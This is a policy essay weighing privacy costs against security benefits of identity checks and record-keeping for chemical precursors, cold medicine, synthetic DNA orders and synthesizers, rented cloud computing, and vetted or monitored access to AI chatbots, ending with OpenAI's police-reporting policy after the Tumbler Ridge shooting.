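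Congress let the programme's legal authority expire on 28 July 2023. The House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it, but Rand Paul, a Republican who has long opposed what he sees as excessive regulation, blocked a quick vote in the Senate. Two years later Congress still had not restored it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the programme, can now offer sites advice and voluntary visits under a scheme called ChemLock, but it cannot require anything of them or check names.

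CISA said that it had been checking about 9,000 names a month, and that over the years it had found more than ten people with possible ties to terrorism. Even if they had all turned up in a single year, that would be about one name in 10,000, and a possible tie doesn't show that someone was planning an attack. Supporters can reply that a rare match matters most at a site full of toxic gas, and that comparing names places very little burden on each worker. They may be right about the comparison itself, but the government also kept the names, which left workers exposed to a leak even after the checks ended. In January 2024, six months after the programme lapsed, hackers broke into the online system that CISA had used for it. The agency found no evidence that they had copied anything, but it warned that they might have seen personal details that sites had submitted between December 2015 and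 July 2023.

### Logging purchases of cold medicine

Drug makers buy their ingredients again and again, so researchers have far more data on drug precursors than on explosives. Some cold medicines contain pseudoephedrine, which the law controls because people can turn it into methamphetamine. Under the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, US shops must keep these medicines behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Buyers must show photo identification and sign a log with their name, address and the time of purchase, and the shop must keep the log for at least two years. Federal law limits purchases to 3.6 grams a day and nine grams in 30 days. Many states also connect pharmacies to a shared electronic system that blocks sales above the limit.

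In *The War on Drugs* (2009), the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia measured the effects of the US government's 1995 shutdown of two large suppliers of methamphetamine precursors. The price of the drug tripled and its purity fell from 90% to 20%. Amphetamine-related hospital admissions fell by 50%, treatment admissions by 35%, and use of the drug among people under arrest by 55%. However, the price returned to normal within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests were close to their old levels within 18 months. Property and violent crime did not fall substantially at any point. The government achieved these temporary effects by closing suppliers, without requiring ordinary customers to sign for medicine.

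In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (2014), Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg found that state limits on sales of cold medicine reduced the number of methamphetamine laboratories by 36%, but they found no matching fall in consumption. Large producers, many of them in Mexico, continued to supply the market, so the laws did not bring the reduction in methamphetamine that many voters probably expected. The laws still did some good, because small home laboratories can catch fire and leave poisonous waste that harms children and neighbours.

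In March 2009, Sally Harpold, a grandmother in Indiana, bought a box of cold medicine for her husband and, less than a week later, a second box for her adult daughter at another pharmacy. Together the boxes contained 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine, above Indiana's limit of three grams a week. That July the police arrested her at home and handcuffed her. A local newspaper printed her photograph with those of other people arrested in a drug sweep. The prosecutor argued that buyers are responsible for knowing the limit, but later let her avoid a conviction.

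The log correctly recorded how much she had bought. The false alarm came from a law that made exceeding the limit an offence whatever the buyer intended, so nobody had to ask why she needed two boxes. An electronic system that refused the second sale would have burdened her less than a paper log that the police read months later, even though it processes more data about everyone. A single case cannot show how often this happens, but it shows how much harm a false alarm can do when exceeding a limit is enough to prove an offence.

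### Substitutes and the people who pay

Controls often move a problem elsewhere without reducing it, which economists call displacement. American methamphetamine production moved abroad. In the EU, sales of explosives precursors shifted from shops to websites, partly because online controls were weaker. According to the European Commission's *Commission cracks down chemical supply behind illegal drugs production*, criminal networks also increasingly make drugs from "designer precursors", substances that are not on the official lists and have no known legitimate use outside research and innovation.

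Lawmakers can respond by controlling the new chemicals one after another. The EU's drugs agency, EUDA (2026), has assessed nine more, and controls on them began on 18 September 2026. The explosives regulation has a similar problem. The Commission can make a new substance reportable fairly quickly, and in an emergency the change takes effect without delay. Restricting a new substance requires a new EU law, although a member state can act alone in the meantime.

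In December 2025 the Commission proposed a single regulation to replace the two EU laws on drug precursors. Its aims include cutting paperwork for firms and adapting the rules more quickly to changes in the drug market (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reports that two committees of the European Parliament backed the draft by 85 votes to four. The draft would ban designer precursors, with safeguards for legitimate research, and require online marketplaces to verify that a seller is authorised before its offer appears.

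Displacement may be less of a problem for controls aimed at terrorists. Drug producers have money, chemists and a constant incentive to find another route. A lone attacker has none of these, and a refused sale might end the plot or delay it until somebody notices. But a terrorist needs to succeed only once, so occasional failures matter more than they do for drug controls, which can be useful just by raising prices. AI could also narrow the difference between the two groups by giving amateurs some of the chemical advice that traffickers pay for, including advice about substitutes. Fixed lists of controlled substances would then go out of date sooner, and governments might want to watch buyers more closely because they would be less sure which goods to watch.

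Controls burden the public most when a chemical has many ordinary uses. A ban on a substance that only researchers need affects a few laboratories, which can apply for an exception. Banning cold medicine would make millions of people worse off, so governments log purchases instead. Logging burdens patients and shopkeepers but misses drug producers who import their ingredients in bulk. The rules are also harder for small shops than for chains, because small shops have fewer staff and less help working out which products contain a listed chemical.

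## Identity checks and records for DNA orders and laboratory equipment

Far fewer people buy custom-made DNA than cold medicine, so checks on DNA orders inconvenience fewer people than pharmacy logs do. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) reports that most DNA orders come from drug companies, universities and contract research or manufacturing firms. Checks on these orders can still reveal more about each customer than a pharmacy log does, because a list of ordered sequences shows what a laboratory is working on.

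### How a firm screens an order

A DNA firm usually checks a customer's identity when the customer opens an account, then checks the sequence, delivery address and payment for each order (*Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis*). *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of rules and guidance from 2024, issued by the US government, the UK government, the International Organization for Standardization and the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), an industry group. All four ask firms to verify every customer's identity, but to investigate why a customer wants the DNA only if the order contains a sequence of concern.

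The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit in Geneva, has written forms that put this into practice. New customers give their name, email address, phone number, delivery address, institution and website. The firm should then check the name against government watchlists, confirm that the email address belongs to the institution and find the delivery address on a map. Most customers don't have to fill in a longer form.

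If software finds a sequence of concern in the order, a staff member reviews it. According to *Screening State of Play*, which draws on 18 interviews with DNA firms and others in the field, the firm then asks the customer for an export licence, or for evidence of a legitimate use and suitable safety procedures, before it fills or cancels the order. The evidence might be a publication, a grant, a government permit or the signature of a biosafety officer, who oversees risky biological work at an institution. If the officer has approved the project, the firm is not expected to judge it independently under the IBBIS guidance.

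Without that signature, staff have to decide whether a stranger's project makes sense. Carter and colleagues report that customers often describe their purpose only as "research purposes". At an IBBIS workshop, a man with a PhD in biomedical engineering tried to assess flagged sequences from several organisms and came away with "new appreciation for the other side". One screening program sorts matches into five levels of risk and others into two, so suppliers may ask an honest customer different questions about the same order.

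### From voluntary checks to a condition of funding

US firms screened DNA orders voluntarily for about twenty years. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA, showing that the technology could be misused. Companies had developed screening software by the mid-2000s, and the government published voluntary guidance in 2010. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) agreed on common standards, partly to stop customers rejected by one firm from simply ordering from another. By 2024 large firms commonly screened orders, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide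 have publicly identifiable screening, although some may screen orders without advertising it.

In 2024 the Biden administration decided that scientists with federal research grants would have to buy DNA and RNA from suppliers that followed a government screening framework. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance. The framework would have applied at first to sequences of at least 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA and RNA), and from October 2026 to sequences of at least 50, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. In May 2025 President Trump gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework, and they missed that deadline by 15 months.

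### What the 2026 policy requires

The White House issued the replacement, the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6), on 5 November 2026 and will phase it in by October 2027. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, sets out the main requirements in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy binds anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences research, directly or through another organisation. They may buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers (machines that make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory) only from approved "Adherent Suppliers". The Department of Health and Human Services will publish a list of these suppliers, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from the research-training provider CITI Program.

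An approved supplier must submit every order of 50 or more nucleotides to a screener that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. The supplier must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test screeners and suppliers by trying to get past them, so firms will no longer just certify their own compliance. Fifty nucleotides is far shorter than most genes, and dangerous organisms share many short stretches of DNA with harmless relatives. A lower threshold therefore produces more false alarms for honest customers unless the software recognises the harmless versions.

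The duty to report could reduce privacy more than the check itself. Screeners will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns that they could not resolve. In the earlier example of 10 million orders a year and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the government receives about 1,000 reports a year about harmless orders if screeners report every flag at once. It receives about ten if suppliers clear up 99% of false alarms by questioning customers and only unresolved concerns are reported. NIST still has to standardise the timing and procedure of these reports, so the policy's effect on privacy depends heavily on that standard.

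Most of those reports would be about people who study dangerous diseases and have good reasons to order flagged sequences, so the collected reports would reveal much of the country's unpublished research on those diseases. Direct reporting does have an advantage, because a supplier that wants to keep a customer may accept a weak explanation, and the FBI might recognise a name that the supplier doesn't.

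### Whether the rules should cover every buyer

*A risk-based framework* cites an estimate that about a quarter of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. A supplier that sells only to private customers can ignore NSTM-6 and charge less than a competitor that pays for screening.

In June 2026 an open letter, *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), asked legislators to make screening mandatory for orders of synthetic DNA and RNA and for the equipment that makes them. The signatories say online ordering has sped up vaccine development and given small teams abilities that only major institutions used to have. But scientists have known for more than two decades how to reconstruct viruses from strands of DNA, and the letter describes ordering as a point in the supply chain where a bad actor could do outsized harm.

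FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page by the think tank that helped organise the letter, lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, several Nobel laureates and leaders of US firms that make DNA. Some of them have a stake in the outcome. Reliable checks on DNA orders would ease the pressure on AI companies to restrict their models, and Mehta and Hopkins warn that large DNA firms can bear the cost of regulation more easily than small rivals. These interests don't make the argument wrong, and an AI company may know better than anyone what its models can teach a novice.

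Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, had already introduced such a bill, S. 3741, in January. The House has its own, H.R. 10197, which has been before the Committee on Energy and Commerce since 31 August (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Both bills lapse if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to merge them and pass the result early in the next Congress. The Department of Commerce would then write binding rules within a year and review them every two years.

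| Measure | Who has to screen | Enforcement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSTM-6 | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Loss of the buyer's funding | In full force from October 2027 |
| S. 3741 | All suppliers that sell to US customers | Audits and attempts to fool the checks | Introduced in January 2026 |
| UK guidance | Nobody, since it is voluntary | None | Published in October 2024 |
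| EU biotechnology proposal | All firms that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Fines of up to 5% of yearly global revenue | Adoption expected in 2027 |

The table relies on NTI and on Mehta and Hopkins, except for the provisions of S. 3741, which come from the Washington Examiner opinion article *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*. Voluntary measures can still involve collecting a lot of personal information. The UK guidance recommends checking a government-issued identity document when a customer orders a sequence of concern, a check that the binding US framework of 2024 did not mention. A US law would also reach beyond the United States. Americans make 30% to 40% of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA, and Mehta and Hopkins think rules for anyone selling to them could reduce the risk from about half of global orders.

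Critics of NSTM-6 mostly argue that it does too little. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a story in *Science*, reports the views of three experts. Drew Endy of Stanford University welcomes the change from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thinks the policy will make misuse harder but finds some key terms vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that biologists can alter DNA without ordering it, and would spend more on vaccines and hospital preparations, which also help against natural epidemics. None of their objections concerns the information that suppliers will collect about researchers.

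The funder Sentinel Bio supports screening, but its staff accept that it may not stay effective. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write that recent advances in biology and AI have made many current methods insufficient without changes. They propose screening shorter sequences, securing benchtop machines and using better algorithms, and they are prepared to give synthesis screening less priority if it becomes less useful. Honest customers would lose the same amount of privacy whether or not attackers could avoid the checks. Comparing orders across suppliers might catch more attackers, but suppliers would have to pool customer data unless cryptography can keep the comparison private.

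Monrad and colleagues also favour "strategic ambiguity", which means revealing too little for an attacker to tell which suppliers might let an order through. This secrecy could harm honest customers too, because a scientist who doesn't know what a supplier checks cannot tell whether a refusal was a mistake.

### Eight years of records

NSTM-6 requires suppliers to keep records for longer than the other systems covered so far.

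| What the record covers | Who keeps it | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of explosives precursors to businesses in the EU | The seller | 18 months |
| Sales of cold medicine in the United States | The shop | At least two years |
| US telephone calls, until 2015 | The NSA | Five years |
| DNA orders under NSTM-6 | The supplier | At least eight years |

CITI Program explains that the duty covers screening records and suppliers' interactions with customers. If that includes every order, suppliers will hold records of 1,600 orders after eight years from a laboratory that places 200 a year, compared with 300 under an 18-month rule. Most sequences are eventually published, but laboratories abandon many projects without publishing them, and a competitor could learn a lot from the failures. The files at least stay with separate suppliers, as they do under the EU's chemical rules.

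Records can help solve a crime that screening failed to prevent. After an outbreak, investigators could compare the germ's genetic sequence with old orders to find out who had bought something similar. The risk of being identified may also deter an attacker. It would not deter someone willing to die, and bombers who used regulated chemicals often bought them under their real names. It is more likely to deter a laboratory worker with a grudge or an extortionist, who would want to escape punishment.

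A supplier could keep flagged orders for eight years and delete the rest after a few months, so it would hold almost no records on most customers. But if the screening software wrongly passed a dangerous order, the supplier would have deleted the record investigators needed. Deleting unflagged orders early is safest when the software is very reliable, and NIST's tests should eventually show how reliable it is.

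### Penalties for a whole institution

A university might restrict its scientists more than NSTM-6 requires to avoid the policy's penalties. NSTM-6 links compliance to the False Claims Act, the US law against defrauding the government. Violators can lose their funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

Suppose a university receives $200 million a year in federal grants, and one of its junior scientists buys a $100 piece of DNA from a supplier that is not on the list. Even if the chance of losing a year's grants is one in 100,000, the expected loss is $2,000, twenty times the price of the order. It would make sense for the university to send every purchase through a central office and forbid unfamiliar suppliers. Banks that report too many customers are needlessly cautious for the same reason.

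Supporters can answer that a rule with weak penalties would change little, and that a university can check a supplier better than a junior scientist can. But the extra work will fall partly on biosafety officers, whose workload Esvelt expects to rise sharply. Their signatures also reassure suppliers, so overworked officers could delay legitimate orders.

### Customers without a familiar institution

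Independent biologists may find it harder to order DNA if suppliers treat only people with university posts as legitimate. The 2024 US framework asked suppliers to confirm that a customer was affiliated with a legitimate institution, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Every supplier that Carter and colleagues consulted considers affiliation, which is somewhat reasonable because an institution's reputation can suffer if its staff do harm.

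Such a test can easily exclude good scientists. An early draft of IBBIS's form for sequences of concern asked any established life sciences institution for a formal sign-off. Reviewers pointed out that some highly reputable laboratories, including some that the Institut Pasteur funds, have no formal approval process. The form now accepts other evidence, such as proof that the laboratory is an established legal entity and provides safety training. The biologist who rents a bench in a community laboratory could probably meet that standard. He would not need to for his harmless enzyme, because IBBIS asks these questions only about sequences of concern.

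A supplier may decide that an unusual customer is not worth the trouble of checking. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per order for checking legitimacy, which is little for a long piece of DNA, but unusual customers take up far more staff time. *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security* summarises public comments on US guidance, in which many respondents named manual review of false alarms as the greatest cost of screening, although most comments did not call the burden undue. If an expert needs an hour to assess a newcomer who wants $100 worth of DNA, the firm may lose money on the sale, whereas a university that orders every week spreads the same hour over hundreds of purchases.

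Checks designed for American or European customers can also mislead firms about people elsewhere. Suppliers told Carter and colleagues that scientists at respected universities in parts of sub-Saharan Africa commonly write from private email accounts. Watchlist checks mix up people with similar names, especially names in non-Latin scripts. Politics may add to the suspicion. Mehta and Hopkins describe how the discovery of an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas, run by Chinese nationals, led to calls for tighter biosecurity measures, especially for Chinese suppliers. Staff who distrust Chinese suppliers might also distrust Chinese customers.

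A video call or an identity document could replace some of these guesses. IBBIS offers both as ways to verify people who order sequences of concern, partly because neither depends on the customer's standing in the life sciences. The independent biologist would reveal more about himself, but the supplier would have less reason to turn him away. Some respondents to the US guidance suggested that the government approve customers in advance and keep a list of restricted ones. Advance approval would spare scientists from proving themselves to every supplier, but it would also create a national register of people who buy DNA. People placed on the restricted list by mistake would need a way to appeal.

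It is hard to know how often suppliers refuse or delay honest customers. NTI's account of NSTM-6 mentions no duty to publish these figures and no right of appeal. If each supplier had to report its refusals, its average delay and how many refusals it later reversed, officials could compare firms and see whether independent biologists or foreign researchers fare worse, without learning any customer's name.

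### Machines that ask permission

Benchtop synthesizers let a laboratory make DNA without placing an order. The 2024 US framework covered their sale. NSTM-6 also requires new machines to refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised, except for limited offline use under conditions that NIST has verified. Checks therefore cover the use of a machine as well as its purchase.

A company might buy its own DNA synthesizer to keep its designs private, but an outside screener could learn about each of them. The laboratory also needs the screener's permission to use its own equipment, so a technical failure or a wrongful suspension could halt its work. If the manufacturer requires verified user accounts, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security suggests under the 2024 framework, its records could show which staff member made what, and when. Without controls, however, one purchase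 could give a buyer years of unchecked access to synthetic DNA.

The policy does not cover machines that laboratories already have. Gronvall worries about these older models. The government encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them but does not require it. A compulsory recall would reach more machines, but officials would first need a list of everyone who owns one. Voluntary exchanges don't require such a list, but they leave some machines in use.

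### Second-hand equipment and automated laboratories

Identity checks at the first sale don't cover resales. CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’* reports on an investigation by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). From 2022 to 2025, two federal departments sold 1,316 pieces of surplus laboratory equipment, some of it to apparent resellers. GAO used invented identities to obtain four pieces that experts said could pose a biosecurity risk. The departments had focused on decontaminating the equipment and had not assessed who might misuse it.

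Only nine of the 1,316 pieces, or 0.7%, were on the US list of goods subject to export controls. GAO recommended that agencies flag listed equipment before they dispose of it and regularly assess the risks of resale. Agencies could begin by withholding or destroying the few riskiest items, which would require no information about buyers. Identity checks on all 1,316 sales would burden small colleges and hobbyists that wanted a used centrifuge, and GAO's success with invented identities suggests that careless checks would achieve little.

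Sentinel Bio, a private biosecurity group, has started a wider programme that will look at contract research firms, automated laboratories that run experiments for remote customers, and suppliers of live pathogens and plasmids (small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes). Monrad and colleagues want to combine signs of misuse from across this supply chain and develop ways to pass them to the police. They also want access to remain cheap and easy for legitimate customers, but admit that nobody yet knows how to design safeguards that are both effective and convenient.

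Combining signals from different suppliers could expose an attacker whose individual purchases all look harmless. It could also reveal almost everything about a small biotechnology company that orders its DNA from one firm, buys plasmids from another and rents time in an automated laboratory. The laboratory's operators have information about the experiment as well as the materials, so they can recognise a dangerous experiment more reliably than a DNA firm can infer one from a sequence. They could refuse to run it without sharing the customer's history.

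## Identity checks for rented computing power and AI services

Companies that rent out computers, unlike those that run experiments for remote customers, usually can't see what their customers are doing. Governments want to know who these customers are because hackers rent servers to launch attacks and AI developers rent thousands of specialised chips to train powerful models. A hacker may spend a few hundred dollars under a false name, whereas a developer spends millions and negotiates a contract, so a check that works for one can be useless for the other.

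### What a cloud provider can see

Cloud companies already know a lot about their customers because they have to bill them and keep the machines running. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) draws on provider interviews and privacy policies to list the data these companies hold. The table starts with the data that reveal least about a person.

| Data | Examples | What they reveal | Whether providers have them |
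|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Number and type of chips, hours of use | The size and cost of a project | Yes, for billing |
| Timing and load | Power use, traffic between machines | Whether the customer is probably training a model or running one | Mostly |
| Identity and payment | Name, address, bank card, internet address, sometimes an identity document | Who the customer is, and where they work | Yes |
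| Content | Programs, training data | Almost everything about the project | Not normally |

The middle of this ranking is debatable. A student's name is more sensitive than the amount of computing power she uses, but a start-up's name is already public, and a rival might pay to learn that the start-up had begun training a large model. Names are also easier to fake than hours of use, because a customer can give false details but can't run a chip without the provider noticing.

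Software can partly work out what a program does without reading it. *Governing Through the Cloud* describes classifiers trained on data from over 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. Using only hardware measurements, the classifiers recognised which of ten types of model a job involved with 95% accuracy. The test jobs were probably more uniform than real ones. Even at 95% accuracy, a provider that checked 10,000 jobs would misjudge about 500, which is a lot if each mistake leads to a report to a regulator.

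### Checks on a few developers or on all foreign customers

In 2023, US cloud companies had no duty to verify customers before renting them advanced AI hardware. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed such a duty, modelled on the rules for banks. It would apply only to customers whose total computing passed a threshold. Providers could calculate that total from the chip-hours they billed. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, then one of the most capable models, which would cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached that threshold.

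Above the threshold, the provider would record a customer company's directors and how the company planned to use the computing power. It would also collect the home address, date of birth and nationality of key staff and of anyone who ultimately owned or controlled the company. It would watch for use that didn't fit the stated purpose and report to the government any customers that matched a "high-risk" profile.

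Egan and Heim argue that their scheme needs no privacy trade-off, because providers already measure usage and wouldn't have to look at code or data. That is a good defence of how the scheme treats content, but the scheme still collects personal details. Its possible signs of high risk include managers holding posts at research institutions in a "country of concern", so the government could receive a report on a company because its chief scientist also teaches in Beijing. Supporters can answer that the scheme is partly meant to enforce export controls on China, and such links are relevant to that.

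The US Department of Commerce's January 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*, would have required US cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers, whether or not they were training AI. According to Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements*, the checks would also have covered foreign owners of at least 25% of a customer. Providers would also have had to report foreigners who rented computing power to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department justified the identity checks by saying that hackers quickly move from one rented server to another, often through resellers that may not record customers' identities.

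A rule for foreigners also affects citizens, since a provider can't tell who is foreign without asking every customer for information. The proposal would also let the Secretary of Commerce restrict accounts for people in an entire country if many users there were involved in attacks, so an honest programmer could lose access because of what others had done.

Some people who commented on an earlier version doubted that identity checks would stop skilled hackers, and others expected foreign customers to move to non-American providers. Many wanted an exemption for following good security practice, which the department adopted. Such an exemption could spare customers from handing over documents, but a provider that works hard to detect abuse may watch their behaviour more closely. Either approach would probably be harder for small companies. i2Coalition's *Comments of Internet Infrastructure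 Coalition* (2024) notes that most of the association's members are small or medium-sized businesses.

### What became of the proposals

Egan and Heim's threshold remains a proposal, and the Commerce Department's rule stalled. In 2025, the AI policy database AGORA listed the rule as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. The rule rested on two presidential orders. President Trump revoked the order behind the reports on AI training in January 2025. The order behind the identity checks is still listed in a 2026 Federal Register notice that extends a national emergency over cyberattacks for another year, so the government could revive those checks, the part of the rule that affects the most people.

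Since then, officials have concentrated on China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains a rule in force since 19 November 2026. The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo, or whose ultimate parent is based there. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing limits. A data centre must therefore find out who ultimately owns its large customers, but the rule doesn't require it to identify every individual who rents a few chips.

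Congress is considering two bills on the same problem. One of them, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the government extend export controls to the remote use of American technology that poses a serious risk to national security or foreign policy, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. In August it was still before the Senate Banking Committee, according to PolicySoup.

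The Cloud Security Act, which two members of the House introduced in June 2026, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse of their services to the Commerce Department, according to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026). A voluntary system gives these companies less reason to report every borderline case than banks have, because banks face fines. It could also treat customers unevenly, because one provider might report conduct that another ignored.

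### Why a high threshold spares most people, and for how long

Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and the threshold is $50 million, or 25 million chip-hours. A student who runs eight chips day and night for a month for her thesis would spend about $11,500, less than 1/4,000 of the threshold. A start-up that runs 1,000 chips for three months would reach about 9% of it, and a leading developer with 20,000 chips would cross it in 52 days. Egan and Heim expect most customers to fall far below the threshold or well above it, so few honest customers would come close by accident.

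A threshold protects most people's privacy only while dangerous abilities remain expensive. The cost of matching GPT-3 fell by about 90% in two years. The table shows what would happen if the ability that worried regulators in this example became cheaper at the same rate.

| Years later | Cost of the same ability | Who spends that much |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50 million | A few leading developers |
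| 2 | $5 million | Well-funded start-ups |
| 4 | $500,000 | Many companies and university laboratories |
| 6 | $50,000 | Small firms and some individuals |

If regulators lowered the threshold to keep up, they would eventually have to identify university laboratories and hobbyists, most of whom would be doing ordinary research. If they left it at $50 million, they would miss people who acquired the ability cheaply, and they would identify more developers each year as the largest projects grew. Egan and Heim want the threshold reviewed regularly and would allow it to rise if society became better at coping with AI's effects. Vaccines and faster software updates could therefore reduce both the harm from attacks and the need to monitor computing.

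A threshold for training also misses attackers who download a finished model and only run it. The attacks on Firefox cost roughly $1,000 per release, and to catch that spending, a threshold would have to be 50,000 times lower than $50 million. Goemans and colleagues suggest that providers could look for unusual surges in computing instead, but they are unsure whether misuse would stand out from legitimate work.

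Goemans and colleagues think several weak signals would work better together. A provider might look at a customer's logs only if software detected signs of dangerous content, computing use jumped, and the verified customer's known work didn't explain both. Providers would then not inspect what most customers do. But a provider can't easily detect dangerous content if a customer rents hardware and runs a model privately. Goemans and colleagues also cite an objection from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, that identity checks by cloud providers conflict with privacy rules.

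### Vetted access to AI models

An AI company that runs its own chatbot has to process every question to answer it, so it can decide what to answer according to who is asking. This is useful in computer security, where a tester trying to protect a network and a criminal trying to break into it may ask the same question.

In April 2025 OpenAI began asking some organisations that build on its models for a government-issued identity document before they could use its most advanced ones. In February 2026 it launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives security professionals who verify their identity more freedom to use its models for defensive work. Anthropic restricted access more narrowly in April 2026, offering Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, only to selected organisations.

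The student writing about attacks on AI models could pass an identity check with her passport, but she couldn't get into a programme for invited organisations. Limiting access to invited organisations would leave her with more privacy but less freedom to inquire. Unlike a similar check by a chemical supplier, the identity check can attach her legal name to every question she asks afterwards. It may also protect her, because a reviewer who knows she studies attacks has less reason to find her questions suspicious.

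Vetting also doesn't exclude dangerous people with good credentials. The five cases Anthropic disclosed in September involved scientists, who might well have passed a check of their profession. An identity check is better at stopping people from opening a new account after a company has banned them.

### Scanning what people write

AI companies also scan conversations for dangerous requests. A DNA firm can compare an order with a list of sequences, but AI companies have no equivalent list for dangerous intentions, so their software has to infer intent from what users write. A novelist, a frightened relative and a would-be murderer may describe the same crime. If a service has 100 million users and wrongly flags one in 10,000, it flags 10,000 innocent people. Employees may then read some of their private conversations to correct the mistake.

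Goemans and colleagues describe a less intrusive design for companies that host models for others. Software examines messages as they pass through, and the company keeps and inspects a log only after a very precise check finds signs of a particular kind of misuse, such as work on a pathogen. The customer's privacy then depends mainly on the false-alarm rate and how long the company keeps flagged conversations. Anthropic's published terms in 2025 allowed it to keep flagged conversations for up to two years, and the scores its software gave them for up to seven years.

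OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in September 2025 that conversations with AI deserve protection like those with a doctor or lawyer. He also defended exceptions under which OpenAI's staff may review conversations involving threats to someone's life, plans to harm others, or society-wide harm such as a massive cyberattack. Doctors also break confidentiality in some emergencies, but they don't usually use software to monitor every patient's conversations for signs of an emergency.

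### Conversations and purchases as records

A chatbot's conversation log can reveal more than a purchase log because it records what people wondered about, including ideas they soon dropped. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day leaves 3,650 entries a year, about 18 times as many as a laboratory that places 200 DNA orders a year. The questions may concern an illness, a marriage or a political doubt that the person has told nobody about. Penney's study found that fear of government surveillance probably led people to read fewer encyclopaedia articles about terrorism, and chatbot users reveal more than those readers did because they type their own thoughts.

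A conversation with a chatbot is also usually weaker evidence of a planned attack than a purchase of materials. The purchase is a step towards the act, whereas people talk about violence for many reasons, such as inventing characters or testing what the chatbot will say, and most do not act on it. But some attacks involve no purchase that a supplier could recognise as dangerous, and then a conversation may be the only warning.

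A conversation can also clear someone, because it often includes their reasons. The pharmacy logs in Indiana showed that Sally Harpold had bought too much cold medicine, but not that the second box was for her daughter. If she had asked a chatbot which medicine to buy for her daughter, that conversation would have supported her account. But companies would have to keep conversations for innocent people to benefit from them, and the same records could be used against people.

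### The Tumbler Ridge shooting and reports to the police

In August 2025 OpenAI said that when its systems detect users who plan to harm others, it sends their conversations to human reviewers, who may tell the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At that time OpenAI did not report users at risk of harming only themselves to the police, to respect their privacy.

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada. Ali reports in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that an investigation found the shooter had made threats on ChatGPT. OpenAI had closed the shooter's account in June 2025 because of messages about violence. Its staff considered telling the police but decided the messages didn't meet the company's standard for a report. The shooter also had a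 second account, which OpenAI found only after the attack.

After the shooting, OpenAI loosened its standard for reporting accounts to the police, and told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under the new rules. But by July, the provincial government was planning legal action over OpenAI's failure to report it, according to *B.C. Government Considering Legal Action Against OpenAI Following Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (Strickland, 2026).

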